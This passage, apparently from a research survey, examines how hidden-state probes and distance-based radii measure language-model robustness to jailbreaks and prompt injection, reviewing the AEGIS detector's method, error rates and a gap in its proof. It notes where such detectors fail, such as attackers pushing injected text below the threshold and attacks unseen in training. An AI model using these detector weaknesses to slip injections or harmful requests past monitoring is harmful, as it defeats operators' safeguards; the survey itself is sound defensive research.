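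This radius does not guarantee robustness to changes in text. For images, dividing a feature margin by the Lipschitz constant gives a safe distance in the input. With text, the smallest edit replaces, adds or removes one token, which may already move the hidden state further than the radius, and an attacker can rewrite the whole prompt. *Alignment of LRMs via Counter-Aligned Few-Shot Conversation Exposure* (2026) describes a probe that separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, but recognised almost none of the harmful ones in most later layers once an attack had put example conversations in front of them. The radius can also understate robustness, because there may be no text that produces the hidden state just across the boundary.

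An input can also cross the probe's boundary without making the model fail. Researchers add the probe after the model is trained, and the model may not use the probe's direction when it generates text. Many probes are also trained to detect harmful prompts, whereas the failure is a harmful response. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), 53% of 6,000 prompts were labelled malicious, but only 8.5% made any of seven models respond harmfully.

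*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) compared successful and failed attacks among disguised harmful prompts. The successful attack had the higher internal harmfulness score in only 22% of comparisons, so an operator who took a high score to mean that an attack would probably work would usually be wrong. The result makes sense if the score is read as a margin. A harmful prompt with a low score lies near the boundary with harmless prompts, or past it, and the model is less likely to refuse it. Predicting that the lower-scoring prompt will succeed would be right in 78% of comparisons, which is useful but well below the 95% or more that the logit margin reached in several robust image classifiers.

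### A radius for detecting injected instructions

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, build a detector called AEGIS on this kind of distance. It leaves the model's weights alone and works as follows:

1. Collect hidden states from several middle layers, for ordinary text and for text with injected instructions.
2. In each layer, compute the direction w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ_I − μ_K), where μ_I and μ_K are the mean hidden states for instructions and ordinary text, and Σ is the covariance of the instruction states. This favours directions in which the means are far apart and instructions vary little. Scale w to length 1.
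3. Set a threshold b that only a small, chosen share of harmless texts exceed.
4. Flag a text if at least Γ layers exceed their thresholds (hard voting), or if the sum of the standardised scores is high enough (soft voting).

For a harmless text below the threshold, the radius in one layer is

R = b − w · h

which is the probe formula with ‖w‖₂ = 1. For hard voting, the radius of the whole detector is the Γ-th smallest of the layers' radii. If three layers have radii of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5 and two votes are enough, the radius is 0.7.

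Chen, Yin and colleagues call this radius exact, but their proof establishes only a lower bound. Suppose two layers must both vote, their directions are at right angles, and their radii are 3 and 4. The shortest perturbation that crosses both boundaries then has length 5, not 4. The proof also adds the same perturbation to every layer, but in a real network each layer changes the perturbation it receives from the previous one.

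A more serious limit is that the radius only protects harmless texts from false alarms. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who tries to hide an injection by moving a text from above the threshold to below it. It also doesn't cover soft voting, which AEGIS uses by default.

AEGIS did well as a detector. On Qwen3-4B, it missed at most 0.21% of injections from any of eight attacks and wrongly flagged 2.9% of harmless texts. (The paper's text gives 0.29%, but the reported accuracy of about 98.5% fits only the higher figure.) On Llama-3.1-8B, it missed up to 3.9% of injections and wrongly flagged 2.0% of harmless texts. InjecGuard, a separate classifier, wrongly flagged 2.4% of the harmless texts used in the Qwen3-4B test but missed 77% of injections from two of the attacks.

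Examples from two of the eight attacks were also used in training, and none of the attacks was designed to evade AEGIS. The gap between AEGIS and PIShield, another detector that reads hidden states, depends mainly on the amount of training data. PIShield flagged 82% of harmless texts after training on 200 examples, but came close to AEGIS's performance with the full set of 20,000.

### Prediction within and across models

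None of these measures has been shown to predict robustness across models. The closest attempt is in *DeepSight* (2026), which plots the separation between harmful and harmless hidden states against attack success for several models. It highlights Mistral-Small-24B, which has a very low separation of 1.89 and an attack success rate of 26.7%, and concludes that poor separation contributes directly to the failures, but one model is too little evidence for that. Like RDI, the measure also describes only where the hidden states are, not how easily an attacker can move them.

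The evidence within single models is better. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) kept an attack fixed and varied the harmless context around it. Across contexts, the average position of the hidden states along a learned direction had a 0.94 correlation with the attack's success rate. The direction came from a probe trained to tell successful attacks from failed ones, so some correlation was expected, but the probe was not trained to compare contexts.

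*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses output probabilities instead of hidden states. It estimates the probability a model assigns to harmful responses and compares this with how often sampling produces one. The rank correlation across prompts was between 0.53 and 0.73 in each of four models. Both quantities measure how likely a harmful response is, so they should agree, much as EBD-2 and PGD accuracy do.

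Researchers have used NeuronTune's attribution scores and NeST's probe weights only to choose what to train. Comparing probe distances across models would also require a common scale, because hidden states differ in dimensions and units from model to model. A reasonable start would be to divide each distance by the spread of harmless prompts along the same direction, as AEGIS does for soft voting. Researchers could then check whether the scaled distances rank a few dozen models by how often attacks succeed, using the same judge throughout and adapting the attacks to each model.
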